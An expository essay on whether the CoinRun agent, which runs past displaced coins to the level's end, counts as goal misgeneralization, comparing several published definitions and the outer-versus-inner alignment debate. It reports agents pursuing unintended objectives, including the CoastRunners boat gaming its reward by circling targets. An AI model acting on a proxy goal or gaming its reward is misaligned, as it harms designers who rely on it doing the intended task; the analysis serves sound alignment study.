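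Hilton and colleagues showed how to trace a feature's effect on behaviour. They edited their network's weights to remove the influence of the buzzsaw feature and tested the edited network on 10,000 levels. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while the rates of other failures hardly changed, so the agent had clearly been using that feature to avoid buzzsaws. The original network lost 32.20 percent of levels to buzzsaws when they were invisible, so the edited network must still have had other ways of detecting them.

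Making the same edit to the coin feature would show whether the actor uses it. The invisible-coin test by Shah and colleagues suggests that the edit would make little difference to how many displaced coins the agent collects, though they tested other networks. Researchers could also activate the coin feature artificially and watch whether the character changes course. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that a similar intervention worked on one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Changing the network's activations, without retraining it, often redirected the agent to a chosen place.

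Later research on CoinRun agents has added less than one might expect. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied two attribution methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, to five kinds of CoinRun agent. Each agent trained on only 10 levels for 1 million steps, so the results may not apply to agents trained on 100,000 levels. When Hilton and colleagues trained a network on 100 levels, its features focused on irrelevant background objects, and its value estimate rose smoothly as if it had memorized the time remaining. An agent trained on 10 levels has even more opportunity to memorize.

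*200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in working out how neural networks compute their outputs, asks whether researchers could build on these techniques to predict the CoinRun failure. Predicting the failure is harder than explaining it afterwards. Someone who inspected Hilton's network only on ordinary levels would have found a working coin detector and a critic that assigned high value to coins, and could reasonably have predicted that the agent would go after a coin wherever it was.

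## Testing the agent against definitions of goal misgeneralization

The trained network's actor goes right and avoids hazards, even when this takes the character away from the only reward in the level. Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends partly on what counts as a goal. Three groups that experimented on CoinRun also published definitions of goal misgeneralization, but each leaves a question unsettled that affects whether this agent qualifies.

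### Low reward and goal-directed behaviour

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there looks more like that of a system pursuing a goal than that of a system without one.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that this definition makes goal-directedness precise but does not define low reward. This matters for CoinRun because the agent's score is low only by some standards. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained collected 59 percent of displaced coins, slightly more than a policy that moved right at random. Marklund and colleagues suggest instead comparing a system's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it. A CoinRun character that nobody controls collects nothing, so the agent does rather well by that standard.

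Its score looks low only next to the score of an agent that seeks coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a comparison of this kind, called regret:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Here *V^R*(*π*; *θ*) is the expected reward of policy *π* on level *θ*, and regret is the gap between this and the highest expected reward any policy could achieve on that level. If the best policy collected nearly every displaced coin, the agent's regret would average about 4 points out of 10, ignoring the discount for delay. On standard levels, it would be close to zero. By this measure, the agent clearly meets the low-reward condition.

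### Agents and devices

For the goal-directedness condition, Langosco and colleagues adopted a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). It formalizes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting what a system will do. One is to work out its mechanics. The other, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to treat the system as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires.

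Some systems are easier to describe by their goals, and others by their mechanisms. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola of a thrown stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, turn on the heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. For the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights, even when the network only reacts to the board without any search.

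In the formal version, a device is a fixed rule that turns inputs into actions, and an agent is whatever acts to maximize some reward function. These are two descriptions that could apply to the same system. To compare them, we take a trajectory *τ*, the record of one run, and ask how probable it is under each. Under the agent description, its probability is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

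For each reward function *R* under consideration, the formula multiplies the probability that something pursuing *R* would produce this run by *η*(*R*), the plausibility we gave *R* in advance. The sum of these products is *p*_agt. The same calculation with fixed rules in place of reward functions gives *p*_dev, the probability of the run under the device description. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if *p*_agt is larger than *p*_dev on average over the policy's runs in the new environment.

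The weights *η*, set in advance, penalize elaborate reward functions, just as we penalize elaborate rules. With no restriction on reward functions, some reward function would fit any behaviour, and the agent description could never be rejected.

The method also works when an agent acts inefficiently. Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with four coloured balloons. In one run the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the fastest route took 36, and the method still favoured the agent description. This is useful for CoinRun, where the trained agent plays imperfectly and sometimes gets stuck.

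### The gridworld calculation

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on a 20×20 grid with four possible moves. They treated each accessible square as a possible goal, all equally likely in advance. Their modeled agent usually takes one of the best moves toward its goal but sometimes slips. Their modeled device has a fixed response to each combination of the type of square in front of it and its own last move, and it slips in the same way. They averaged over all possible rates of slipping.

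They then scored four kinds of behaviour. The scores are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Score as agent | Score as device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
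| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Going to the goal's old location is the gridworld version of goal misgeneralization. Its scores under the agent and device descriptions differ by 15.9. Orseau and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the agent description makes the behaviour *e*^15.9, or about eight million, times more probable than the device description does.

The random wandering represents a capability failure by a policy that had learned only one path and had not learned how to act away from it. Neither description predicts the wandering well, but the odds favor "device" by about 14 to 1. This is the correct result for a capability failure, though the margin is much smaller.

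The comparison classifies both the policy with the right goal and the policy with the wrong one as agents. It therefore can't detect misgeneralization without the low-reward condition, which Langosco and colleagues left undefined.

A more serious limitation is that Langosco and colleagues scripted these runs instead of taking them from a trained network. For the misgeneralizing behaviour, they used the shortest path from a random start to the old goal location, to imitate their maze agents. The calculation shows that the definition can be used to distinguish a purposeful path from a random one when we already know which is which. They did not do the calculation for the CoinRun network, and they acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that it is hard to choose sensible weights for the goals in advance. They classify the CoinRun agent as a case of goal misgeneralization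 using the informal version of their definition, in which the agent continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward.

### Being able to do the intended task

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing some task well, without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization then has three conditions in the test setting:

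- The behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- It is consistent with some other goal.
- The model has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal.

The CoinRun agent meets the first condition because it is poor at collecting displaced coins. Shah and colleagues require the other goal to be a non-trivial task on which the model scores nearly as high as possible, and they identify that goal as reaching the end of the level. Several goals may fit the same behaviour, so their definition doesn't require us to choose between "go right" and "reach the end".

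Shah and colleagues add the capability condition to Langosco and colleagues' definition, and this can change how a failure is classified. Suppose the agent has become unable to go after a coin in the middle of a level. Its run to the end could still count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

They provisionally call a model capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task well quickly, compared with training a model from scratch. Their simplest illustration is an imaginary assistant that books flights by weighting cost, number of stops and night travel. Changing the weights could make it choose the most expensive flight, so it is capable of that task, but it isn't capable of choosing the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights because it has no feature for them.

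It is unclear whether anyone could quickly tune the CoinRun agent to collect displaced coins. In training it never had to turn back for a coin, and it may never have learned to. But it would seldom need to if it steered toward each coin as it came into view, because the character starts at the left-hand end and nearly every displaced coin is ahead of it at first. It would mostly need to run, jump, dodge and land on a chosen spot, and the standard agent does the first three well.

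It is less clear whether the agent has anything like the missing feature in the flight example, which here would be the ability to recognise a coin away from the end wall. jbkjr and Langosco found only inconclusive evidence that a CoinRun network can do this, and Trinh and colleagues suspected that the last layers of their network did not represent the coin at all. If the early layers detect coins and the later ones discard the information, a little tuning might restore the connection. If no layer detects a coin in an unfamiliar place, tuning would first have to build a detector.

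The best evidence for quick tuning is an agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained on displaced-coin levels for an extra 100,000 timesteps, after which it collected 72 percent of the coins. That is fast compared with starting over, since the standard agent trains for 200 million timesteps. However, this agent received different input, including the two previous images and a record of its actions, so the standard agent might not learn as quickly. It is also debatable whether collecting 72 percent of the coins counts as doing the task well. A direct test would be to continue training the standard agent on displaced-coin levels and count how many timesteps it needs to match a new network trained on those levels from the start.

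The condition requires the model's capabilities to include those "necessary" for the intended goal. On a more lenient reading, these are just the component skills, which are what Shah and colleagues list in their own examples. For a gridworld agent that collects too many shields, they list collecting apples, collecting shields and dodging monsters. The corresponding list for CoinRun would be running, jumping and avoiding hazards. The agent plainly has those skills, so on this reading it meets the condition without any tuning test. The stricter reading requires that the agent can be quickly tuned to do the whole task. It probably meets that requirement too, but the evidence comes from a different network.

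### Matching a maximizer of another reward

Armstrong and colleagues give the most compact definition. Let 𝓔 be the training levels and 𝓔′ the test levels, let *R* be the intended reward, and write *π^R* for a policy that maximizes *R*. An agent with policy *π* undergoes goal misgeneralization if some other reward function *R*′ exists such that

$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \text{ on both } \mathcal{E} \text{ and } \mathcal{E}'$$

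$$\pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \text{ on } \mathcal{E} \text{ but not on } \mathcal{E}'$$

In words, the agent behaves like a maximizer of *R*′ everywhere, but like a maximizer of *R* only on the training levels. For CoinRun, they take *R* to be 1 when the agent first gets the coin and *R*′ to be 1 when it first reaches the right end of the level. These rewards coincide on the training levels, so any agent that plays the standard game well passes there, and only the test levels can rule it out.

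As written, it is too easy to satisfy. Take any agent that plays well in training and has no memory, and define a reward that gives 1 whenever an action is the one this agent would take:

$$R'(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent maximizes this reward on every level, including levels where the agent breaks down. An agent that froze whenever a coin appeared in an unfamiliar place would satisfy the definition, because its *R*′ would reward freezing. Armstrong and colleagues rule out such cases in their accompanying text by requiring the agent to keep acting capably, but their formula doesn't include that requirement. Langosco and colleagues' formula handles the problem better because it can give contrived rewards very little prior weight.

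Holding Armstrong and colleagues to the *R*′ they name avoids this difficulty but raises another. Touching the coin ends a standard level. If it also ends a displaced-coin level, a true maximizer of *R*′, whose only goal is to reach the right-hand end, would jump over or go around coins in the middle wherever it could, since touching one would stop the run early.

The trained agent doesn't appear to do this. It touched the coin in 59 percent of Armstrong and colleagues' test levels. Unless the coin was at the end, each of those runs would have stopped before reaching the goal that *R*′ describes. Shah and colleagues' agents collected about as many coins when they could see them as when they couldn't, which suggests that they were indifferent to coins rather than avoiding them. If the task is reaching the end, the agent may also fall short of the nearly optimal score that Shah and colleagues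 require, because a coin can stop it before it gets there.

The agent therefore behaves like a maximizer of *R*′ that has never learned that coins end levels. We would expect this from its training, where the coin was always at the end of the level and avoiding one would have meant missing the other. Whether this is close enough depends on what "≈" means, which Armstrong and colleagues don't specify. The definition fits if we compare individual moves, since the agent and the ideal maximizer may differ for only a few timesteps near each coin. It also fits if we compare how the two would play with the coin removed. It may not fit if we compare how often they reach the end, which may differ a great deal.

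### The objection that going right is only a habit

All three definitions assume that the agent pursues a goal. One could object that "go right, and jump when something is in the way" describes a habit, and that calling it a goal adds nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* draws the relevant distinction between goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a shortcut reward function, and cases in which it learns a shortcut policy. If its usual moves stopped working, an agent with a shortcut reward function would find new ways to reach the end of the level, while one with a shortcut policy would keep making the same moves.

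The gridworld experiments by Orseau and colleagues give the objection some support. When their triangle followed the walls, the device description fit much better than the agent description. They note that "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts the triangle's path without assuming that it wants to avoid walls. A triangle running in circles scored 18.01 as a device and 37.48 as an agent, where lower is better. CoinRun's "go right" looks uncomfortably similar to these rules. Reaching a particular square from random starting points takes different moves from different places, whereas the end of a CoinRun level is always to the right.

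A simplified case, which neither group tested, shows how much this matters. An object on a grid of 400 squares moves right along a straight corridor to its far end. Under Langosco and colleagues' advance weights, the hypothesis that the object is heading for that particular square starts with a weight of 1 in 400. A device needs only one response, which is to move right again if the way is clear and the last move was to the right. There are four possible moves, so a quarter of all devices have this response. Both descriptions predict each move equally well, so the device description ends up with 100 times the weight of the goal hypothesis.

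Now add obstacles that each require a particular response. Every new kind of situation divides the share of suitable devices by four, while the weight of the goal stays the same. With *k* kinds of situation, the odds in favour of "agent" are

$$\frac{4^k}{400}$$

With four kinds of situation, the odds still favor the device description, 400 to 256. With five, they favor the agent description, 1,024 to 400, and with ten, they favor it by about 2,600 to 1.

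By this measure, running to the right doesn't make the CoinRun agent goal-directed, but getting past saws, pits and moving enemies on the way might. When to jump depends on the type of obstacle, its distance and, for an enemy, the direction it is moving. The agent handles these obstacles in arrangements it has never met, which a short list of fixed responses probably couldn't do. However, the calculation favors the agent description because it treats the best moves toward each goal as known and ignores the computation needed to find them. Orseau and colleagues warn that if computation time counts against devices but not against agents, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest giving agents lower prior weights to compensate.

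Some reinforcement learning researchers use "habit" in a narrower sense, of which the CoinRun agent is a poor example. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a T-shaped maze where a green or purple signal at the start showed which of two goals was correct. Once an agent had settled on a separate path for each colour, it no longer needed to remember the signal, because it could choose the correct goal from its position. The agents' performance dropped when the researchers added a patch of ice that pushed them from one path to the other.

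The agents in that maze had created the misleading correlation themselves by always taking the same two paths. Suau and colleagues contrast this with the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, where the training environment itself links reward to location. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is at the right-hand end however the agent moves. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, describes habits as shortcuts that work only along the paths an agent usually takes. The CoinRun agent keeps going right on new terrain, and when it can pass through the end wall, it continues into an area it never entered in training.

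An experimenter could test whether the agent has a goal to the right or a habit of moving right by knocking the character backwards or dropping it into a pocket whose only exit is to the left. An agent with the goal should take the detour, while one with the habit should press against the wall. In one run, Armstrong and colleagues' agent kept jumping at the end wall, which looks more like the habit, but there was no route past that wall, so the run doesn't settle the question.

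### Replies to the objection

A defender of the label can accept that the network reacts only to its current image, because the AlphaGo example shows that a purely reactive system can still be easiest to predict by its goal. jbkjr and Langosco used "goal" in this way from the start, to mean what the agent appears to optimize when we take the intentional stance. This defense holds only if attributing a goal to the agent predicts its behavior better than a short rule would. It doesn't in an empty corridor, but it probably does in a level full of moving enemies, though nobody has measured by how much.

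Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the network to have an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. It is enough that the agent reliably reaches the end of difficult levels. Anyone who insists that a goal must exist somewhere in the network is using a different concept, and would have to show that it is more useful for predicting failures. The drawback of such a permissive definition is that it also includes habits, as long as they let the agent perform a non-trivial task well.

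Langosco has since conceded that the 2022 definition has many flaws, but knew of no alternative without similarly large ones. One is that an agent's goal might concern things outside the game, which a reward function over game situations cannot describe. This hardly affects CoinRun, since going right is easy to describe within the game. Another concern is that it is questionable to extend a reward function to situations that never came up in training, such as CoinRun's displaced coins.

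Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue more radically that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because any measurement shows only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. Part of their argument concerns how specifically to describe a goal. The goal of a mouse heading for cheese could be to get this piece of cheese, to get any cheese, or to end its hunger. The CoinRun agent's goal could likewise be "go right", "go right without dying" or "go right until the level ends", and the standard levels hardly distinguish these.

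They also describe a maze with no cheese. Wandering at random is as good a way of seeking cheese there as any other, so a measure based on optimal behaviour cannot distinguish random wandering from cheese-seeking. The standard CoinRun levels have a similar problem, because going right and seeking the coin are equally good in them.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions, but Orseau and colleagues built their method on that premise and describe its output as a subjective probability. In the corridor example, the answer changes with the number of possible goals and the kinds of device we allow. That is a good reason to state those choices, and to distrust anyone who reports that the agent "has" a goal without stating them. It is a weaker reason to drop the classification, because most reasonable choices give the same answer for some behaviour, such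 as random wandering or purposeful travel through a maze.

### Which definitions the agent meets

| Definition | Does the agent meet it? | What the answer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Probably | "Low" means low compared with an agent that seeks coins. Avoiding hazards takes more than a few fixed responses. Nobody has computed the agent and device probabilities for this network. |
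| Shah and colleagues | Yes, if "capabilities" means component skills; probably, if the agent must be quickly tunable to the whole task | Reaching the end counts as a task the agent does well, even though an accidental coin can end the run early. The standard agent can be tuned about as easily as a related one. |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, but loosely | "≈" allows for the agent's failure to avoid coins, and the text's requirement of capable behaviour counts as part of the definition. |

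All three definitions take the written reward function as given, so someone who blames the reward can accept every answer in the table.

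## Deciding whether the reward was wrong

Whether the reward was wrong depends first on whether "the reward" means the values the agent received in training or the function that produced them.

### What the training feedback left open

Suppose the designers had rewarded arrival at the coin's usual spot beside the end wall instead of touching the coin. On every standard level, the agent would have received the same numbers at the same moments, so an observer who watched the screen and saw the rewards could not work out which rule was in force:

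$$\frac{P(\text{feedback} \mid \text{the rule rewards the coin})}{P(\text{feedback} \mid \text{the rule rewards its usual spot})} = 1$$

When the ratio is 1, more levels of the same kind add no evidence. Shah and colleagues' agents had about a thousand times as many training levels available as Langosco and colleagues' agents, and they also ran past the coin.

The ratio is exactly 1 only for the coin's usual spot. A rule that rewarded touching the end wall would differ slightly, because a character could jump over the coin and hit the wall without earning the reward. Training may therefore have contained a little evidence against "reach the wall", but none against "reach the coin's usual spot".

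Langosco and colleagues accept this point and describe the "mapping from state to reward" in CoinRun as underspecified. They conclude that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable there if the inductive biases of the training method don't match the behaviour the designers want. By the same reasoning, if an agent did learn to seek coins on these levels, it would be because of those biases and not the feedback.

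Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to one in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer from someone's behaviour what reward they are maximizing. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and they cite a 2016 paper by Amin and Singh that distinguishes two reasons for this. In representational unidentifiability, the candidate rewards differ in a way that never affects which policy is better. For example, no behaviour could reveal whether every reward had been doubled. In experimental unidentifiability, the same behaviour is best under all the candidates in every situation observed so far, but not in some other situation. CoinRun has the experimental kind, because moving the coin immediately distinguishes the two rules.

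Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary flight-booking assistant with the same problem. It watches a customer, Alice, choose from two lists of flights, then fits weights for cost, number of stops and night travel to her choices. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit her choices equally well, but they favor expensive night flights, so the assistant books the flight on the next list that she would like least.

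Alice's choices were accurate evidence of her preferences, but there was too little of it to determine what those preferences were. This gives no reason to think that her preferences were wrong or that she chose badly. If CoinRun is a problem of this kind, its reward was uninformative on the standard levels, which is different from being wrong.

### What the reward function covers

The designers left no gap in the reward function, although the phrase "mapping from state to reward" could suggest they did. The function gives 10 when the character touches the coin, wherever the coin is, so Langosco and colleagues did not have to extend it to cover their test levels. However, the training levels don't provide enough information for anyone to recover the full function.

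| Situation | Occurs on standard levels? | Reward for the coin | Reward for the coin's usual spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle of a level, no coin there | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| At the usual spot, touching the coin | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| In the middle of a level, touching a displaced coin | No | 10 | 0 |
| At the usual spot, no coin there | No | 0 | 10 |

The complaint and the defence are both right, because they cover different sets of situations. The agent had no way of telling the rules apart in the situations that occur on standard levels, but the designers specified the reward correctly for all four situations, including those the agent never met.

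Shah and colleagues' wording can be confusing because their paper's subtitle refers to correct specifications, yet they call the feedback underspecified in the text. By "specification" they mean the scoring function, while "underspecified" describes the data, which for many reinforcement learning methods is a record of situations, actions and the reward values that followed.

Some cases of goal misgeneralization have more informative feedback than this. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid earns a reward for collecting apples and a penalty when a monster hits it. Shields protect it but earn no reward. They trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth having. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Its training feedback did distinguish apples from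 shields, because it was sometimes rewarded for apples and never for shields. CoinRun's feedback contained no such distinction, so the argument for blaming the reward is stronger there.

### Scoring the behaviour with the original reward

Alignment researchers often frame the question as a choice between outer and inner misalignment. Outer alignment means writing a reward function that captures what people want, and inner alignment means getting the trained policy to pursue it. MIT's *Week 3*, a course outline on inner alignment, includes goal misgeneralization.

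The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a behavioural test in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022). We train a policy until it earns high reward, then put it in a new environment without training it further. Incompetent behaviour there counts as a capability failure. If the policy behaves competently but undesirably, we score its behaviour with the original reward function. A high score means reward misspecification (outer misalignment), and a low score means goal misgeneralization (inner misalignment).

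The CoinRun agent is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, because any run in which it passes the coin without touching it scores 0, the lowest possible score. Judging single runs also avoids having to decide what average score counts as low, since runs in which the agent picks up the coin by accident don't show the unwanted behaviour. The CoastRunners boat that circled a lagoon hitting targets had a faulty reward, because its unwanted behaviour scored very well.

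Ngo warns that the test depends on applying the original reward in the new environment. When the new environment is very different, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward to it, and the two labels become harder to tell apart. Moving a coin is a small change that doesn't cause this problem.

In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. The training goal was both yellow and a line, but each test object had only one of those features. Langosco and colleagues therefore call this goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant lines and not gems, a condition they don't need for CoinRun.

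### Comparing objectives or checking the feedback

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is the one they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. A mismatch between the ideal and design objectives is specification gaming, and a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, the ideal and design objectives are both "collect the coin", but the revealed objective is "go right" or "reach the end", so the failure is goal misgeneralization.

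In 2023, Rohin Shah compared this objective-based test with a generalization-based one, which requires looking only at the feedback the system received in training. The failure is outer misalignment if that feedback was bad, and inner misalignment if the feedback was good but the system still behaved badly in new situations.

One way to check for bad feedback is to look for a moment in training when the agent was rewarded for something its designers didn't want. The boat was rewarded this way on every lap of the lagoon. This never happened to the CoinRun agent in training, because it earned 10 only when it touched a coin. The feedback would also have been right for actions the agent might not have tried on those levels. For example, jumping over the coin and stopping at the wall would have earned nothing.

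Shah points out that this verdict depends on what we mean by good feedback. Under a stricter standard, feedback should reward good results only when the system produces them for good reasons. By that standard, CoinRun's feedback was bad, because it gave the full 10 points to an agent that touched the coin only because the coin was in its way. To meet it, the designers would have needed a reward based on the network's internal workings, or some other way of finding out why the agent moved as it did. Researchers still dispute whether CoinRun networks can even recognise a displaced coin, so leaving out such a reward was hardly an oversight.

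Shah thinks it is a mistake to try to classify every failure as outer or inner, because many don't fit cleanly into either category. Failures are especially hard to classify when people give the rewards, because it is often unclear what they would have rewarded in situations that never came up. But Shah treats CoinRun as a clear case of goal misgeneralization and CoastRunners as a clear case of specification gaming. The CoinRun reward is a line of code, and people agree on what it gives when the coin is moved.

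### Changing the reward without changing the agent

A thought experiment shows how much these verdicts depend on that line of code. Suppose the designers had written "10 for reaching the coin's usual spot", with the level ending at that moment, and had changed nothing else. Start two training runs, one with each reward, from the same initial network and the same random numbers. Each update produces new weights *θ* from the old weights and the latest batch of experience *D*:

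$$\theta_{k+1} = U(\theta_k, D_k)$$

The two networks start with the same weights, so they play their first batch of levels identically. The rewards in that batch are also identical, so the first update is too. The same reasoning applies to every later batch. If the computer repeats its calculations exactly, the two networks therefore have the same weights after 200 million timesteps.

On a level where the coin has been moved and the designers still want the agent to get it, both agents make the same moves and run past the coin. The agent trained with the coin reward scores 0, and the agent trained with the location reward scores 10.

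| Test | Trained with the coin reward | Trained with the location reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo's high-or-low test | Goal misgeneralization | Reward misspecification |
| Shah's objective-based test | Goal misgeneralization | Reward misspecification |
| Shah's generalization-based test, judging feedback by results | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |

Two of the tests label identical networks with identical histories differently. Langosco and colleagues' definition would too, because it treats the reward the agent trained on as the intended objective. The generalization-based test gives both agents the same label because both received the same feedback, which rewarded an agent only when it had just touched a coin.

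This seems to support an objection someone raised in reply to Shah. A reward the agent never received cannot have shaped it, so it makes no sense to classify the agent by what the reward function would have given on levels it never played. Shah agreed that this was another reason to be sceptical of the objective-based test.

The objection is correct about causes. The 0 that the coin reward gives at the end of a displaced-coin level cannot explain the agent's behaviour, since it played no part in training. It would be equally mistaken to say that the location reward made the other agent run past the coin. The feedback the agents received and the way their networks generalized from it explain the behaviour.

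But a label can also help predict what will happen when someone uses the reward function again. Suppose an engineer adds levels with the coin moved and resumes training. Running past the coin earns nothing under the coin reward, so training discourages it, but it earns 10 under the location reward, so training reinforces it. Although the two agents are identical now, the one with the coin reward needs only new levels, while the one with the location reward also needs a new reward.

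Rewriting the location reward alone would not change the agent. Shah points out that, in general, correcting feedback has no effect on the resulting system if the feedback was wrong only in situations that never arise in training. The generalization-based test has the opposite weakness. It classifies the agent with the location reward as a case of goal misgeneralization. The usual remedy for that is more varied training, but varying the levels while keeping the location reward would make the problem worse. The engineer would discover this only after the new levels had produced some bad feedback.

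The label also depends on what the designers wanted. Suppose they saw the coin as a marker for the end of the level and wanted the character to complete it. The reward function would then be at fault, and the agent trained with the coin reward would be doing the right thing when it ran past a displaced coin, even though it scored 0. Under Ngo's test, the outer and inner labels apply only to undesirable behaviour, so neither would apply here. Ngo notes that without this condition, a policy could count as inner misaligned while doing what people want.

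The CoinRun agent had no practical job to do, so its intended goal is partly up to the experimenters. "Collect the coin" is a natural choice, since only the coin earns a reward in the game. Given that choice, the reward function was right on both the standard and the displaced-coin levels. The training feedback was correct, but it was the same whether the agent pursued the coin or the coin's usual spot. So "reward misspecification" is the wrong label, unless "the reward" also includes the choice of levels.

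### Whether the training levels are part of the specification

John Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argued that outer alignment concerns the objective and the training environment together, and that they are aligned only if every system that performs well in training also performs well in deployment. One of Wentworth's examples is a virus that evolved among the rodents of one island and spreads badly on the mainland. The virus has no goal, and it fails because reproducing on the island was a poor guide to reproducing elsewhere.

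The mathematical version of the argument starts from the policies that maximize expected reward on the training distribution:

$$\Pi^*_{\text{train}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$$

If a trained policy behaves badly and belongs to this set, a bad policy got the highest score under the objective and environment together, which is an outer alignment failure. Otherwise, the training procedure failed to find the best policy. Wentworth reserves "inner alignment" for this second case, and in particular for a learned optimizer that exploits flaws in the training procedure.

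The real CoinRun agent is not quite optimal, since it sometimes dies on standard levels, but that isn't why it misses displaced coins. A perfect player that always ran to the end would earn the maximum reward on standard levels and would also miss displaced coins. CoinRun is therefore an outer alignment failure by Wentworth's definition.

However, the argument leaves out that a perfect coin-seeker is also among the best policies, since it ties with the end-seeker on the standard levels. Wentworth's definition requires every top-scoring policy to be acceptable. Another participant in the discussion proposed a standard closer to the reverse, under which a failure is generally outer if training cannot end with an acceptable policy. That participant would call the failure inner if an acceptable policy is among the best but the data push training toward a bad one. Some of CoinRun's best policies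 are acceptable and others are not, so the two standards give different answers. In CoastRunners, a boat that simply finished the race would score less than one circling the lagoon, so the reward fails by either standard.

Ngo objected in the comments that Wentworth's definition would make practically every deployment failure an outer one. Training can never include every situation a system will meet, so one could always call the training environment inadequate. Wentworth replied that the environments need not be identical if the system's architecture is robust to the relevant changes, and gave methods that learn causal structure as an example. A change of architecture might therefore fix CoinRun's failure even if it counts as "outer", so someone can accept Wentworth's definition without thinking that the designers should have written a different reward.

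Ngo suspected that they were talking past each other, because Wentworth was grouping the environment with the objective and Ngo was not. Evan Hubinger, who had helped to introduce the term "inner alignment", confirmed that his definition of outer alignment concerned only the objective. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, written shortly afterwards, defines an objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, is trying to do what people want. The coin reward fits this definition well, at least if people want the agent to get the coin, because a policy that ignores the coin is no longer optimal once the data include levels where the coin has been moved.

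Wentworth questioned the appeal to unlimited data. An infinite supply of standard levels would not help, and if the data mix two kinds of situation, the best policy may depend on the proportions. This is a problem when doing better in one situation means doing worse in the other. It mostly doesn't apply to CoinRun, because an agent can seek the coin on displaced-coin levels with little or no loss of score on standard ones. Any fixed share of displaced-coin levels, however small, would therefore favour the coin-seeker. How large a share a real network needs to learn to seek the coin is a separate question about training.

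Shah warned against judging a reward only on the training distribution. Suppose lava never appears in a grid during training, but the reward function mistakenly gives 100 points for stepping in it. An agent that walks into lava whenever it can is maximizing its reward. Both the function and the agent pass if we check the function only on the training situations and the agent only against the function. Shah preferred to check the reward on the training distribution and the agent's behaviour in deployment, which would reveal the agent's failure. In this terminology, CoinRun is an inner alignment failure.

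In a later update to the post, Wentworth accepted that Hubinger and Ngo were counting generalization errors as inner failures by definition, and called their division of the problem reasonable but the names misleading. Wentworth was also willing to split the original notion of outer alignment into whether the reward function would favour good policies in deployment and whether policies that do well in training also do well in deployment. The coin reward would favour good policies in deployment, but the agent's success in training doesn't carry over. This split largely removes the disagreement with Langosco and colleagues about CoinRun.

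Ngo's usage has changed too. In the 2020 discussion, Ngo applied "inner alignment" only to agents that run an internal search for ways to achieve their own objective, and classed other generalization failures as robustness problems. Nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent runs such a search, so its failure would have counted as a robustness problem. Ngo's 2022 test doesn't require a search, and under it the same agent counts as inner misaligned. Calling the CoinRun failure "inner" or "outer" is therefore ambiguous without a definition.

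There is still a good argument for counting the levels as part of the specification. The designers of an AI system choose its training environment as well as its reward, and a reward that can teach the intended goal only on suitable levels is an incomplete instruction. But "specification" then covers two design choices, so an engineer told that the specification was wrong still has to ask whether to change the reward function or the level generator.

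### One problem or two

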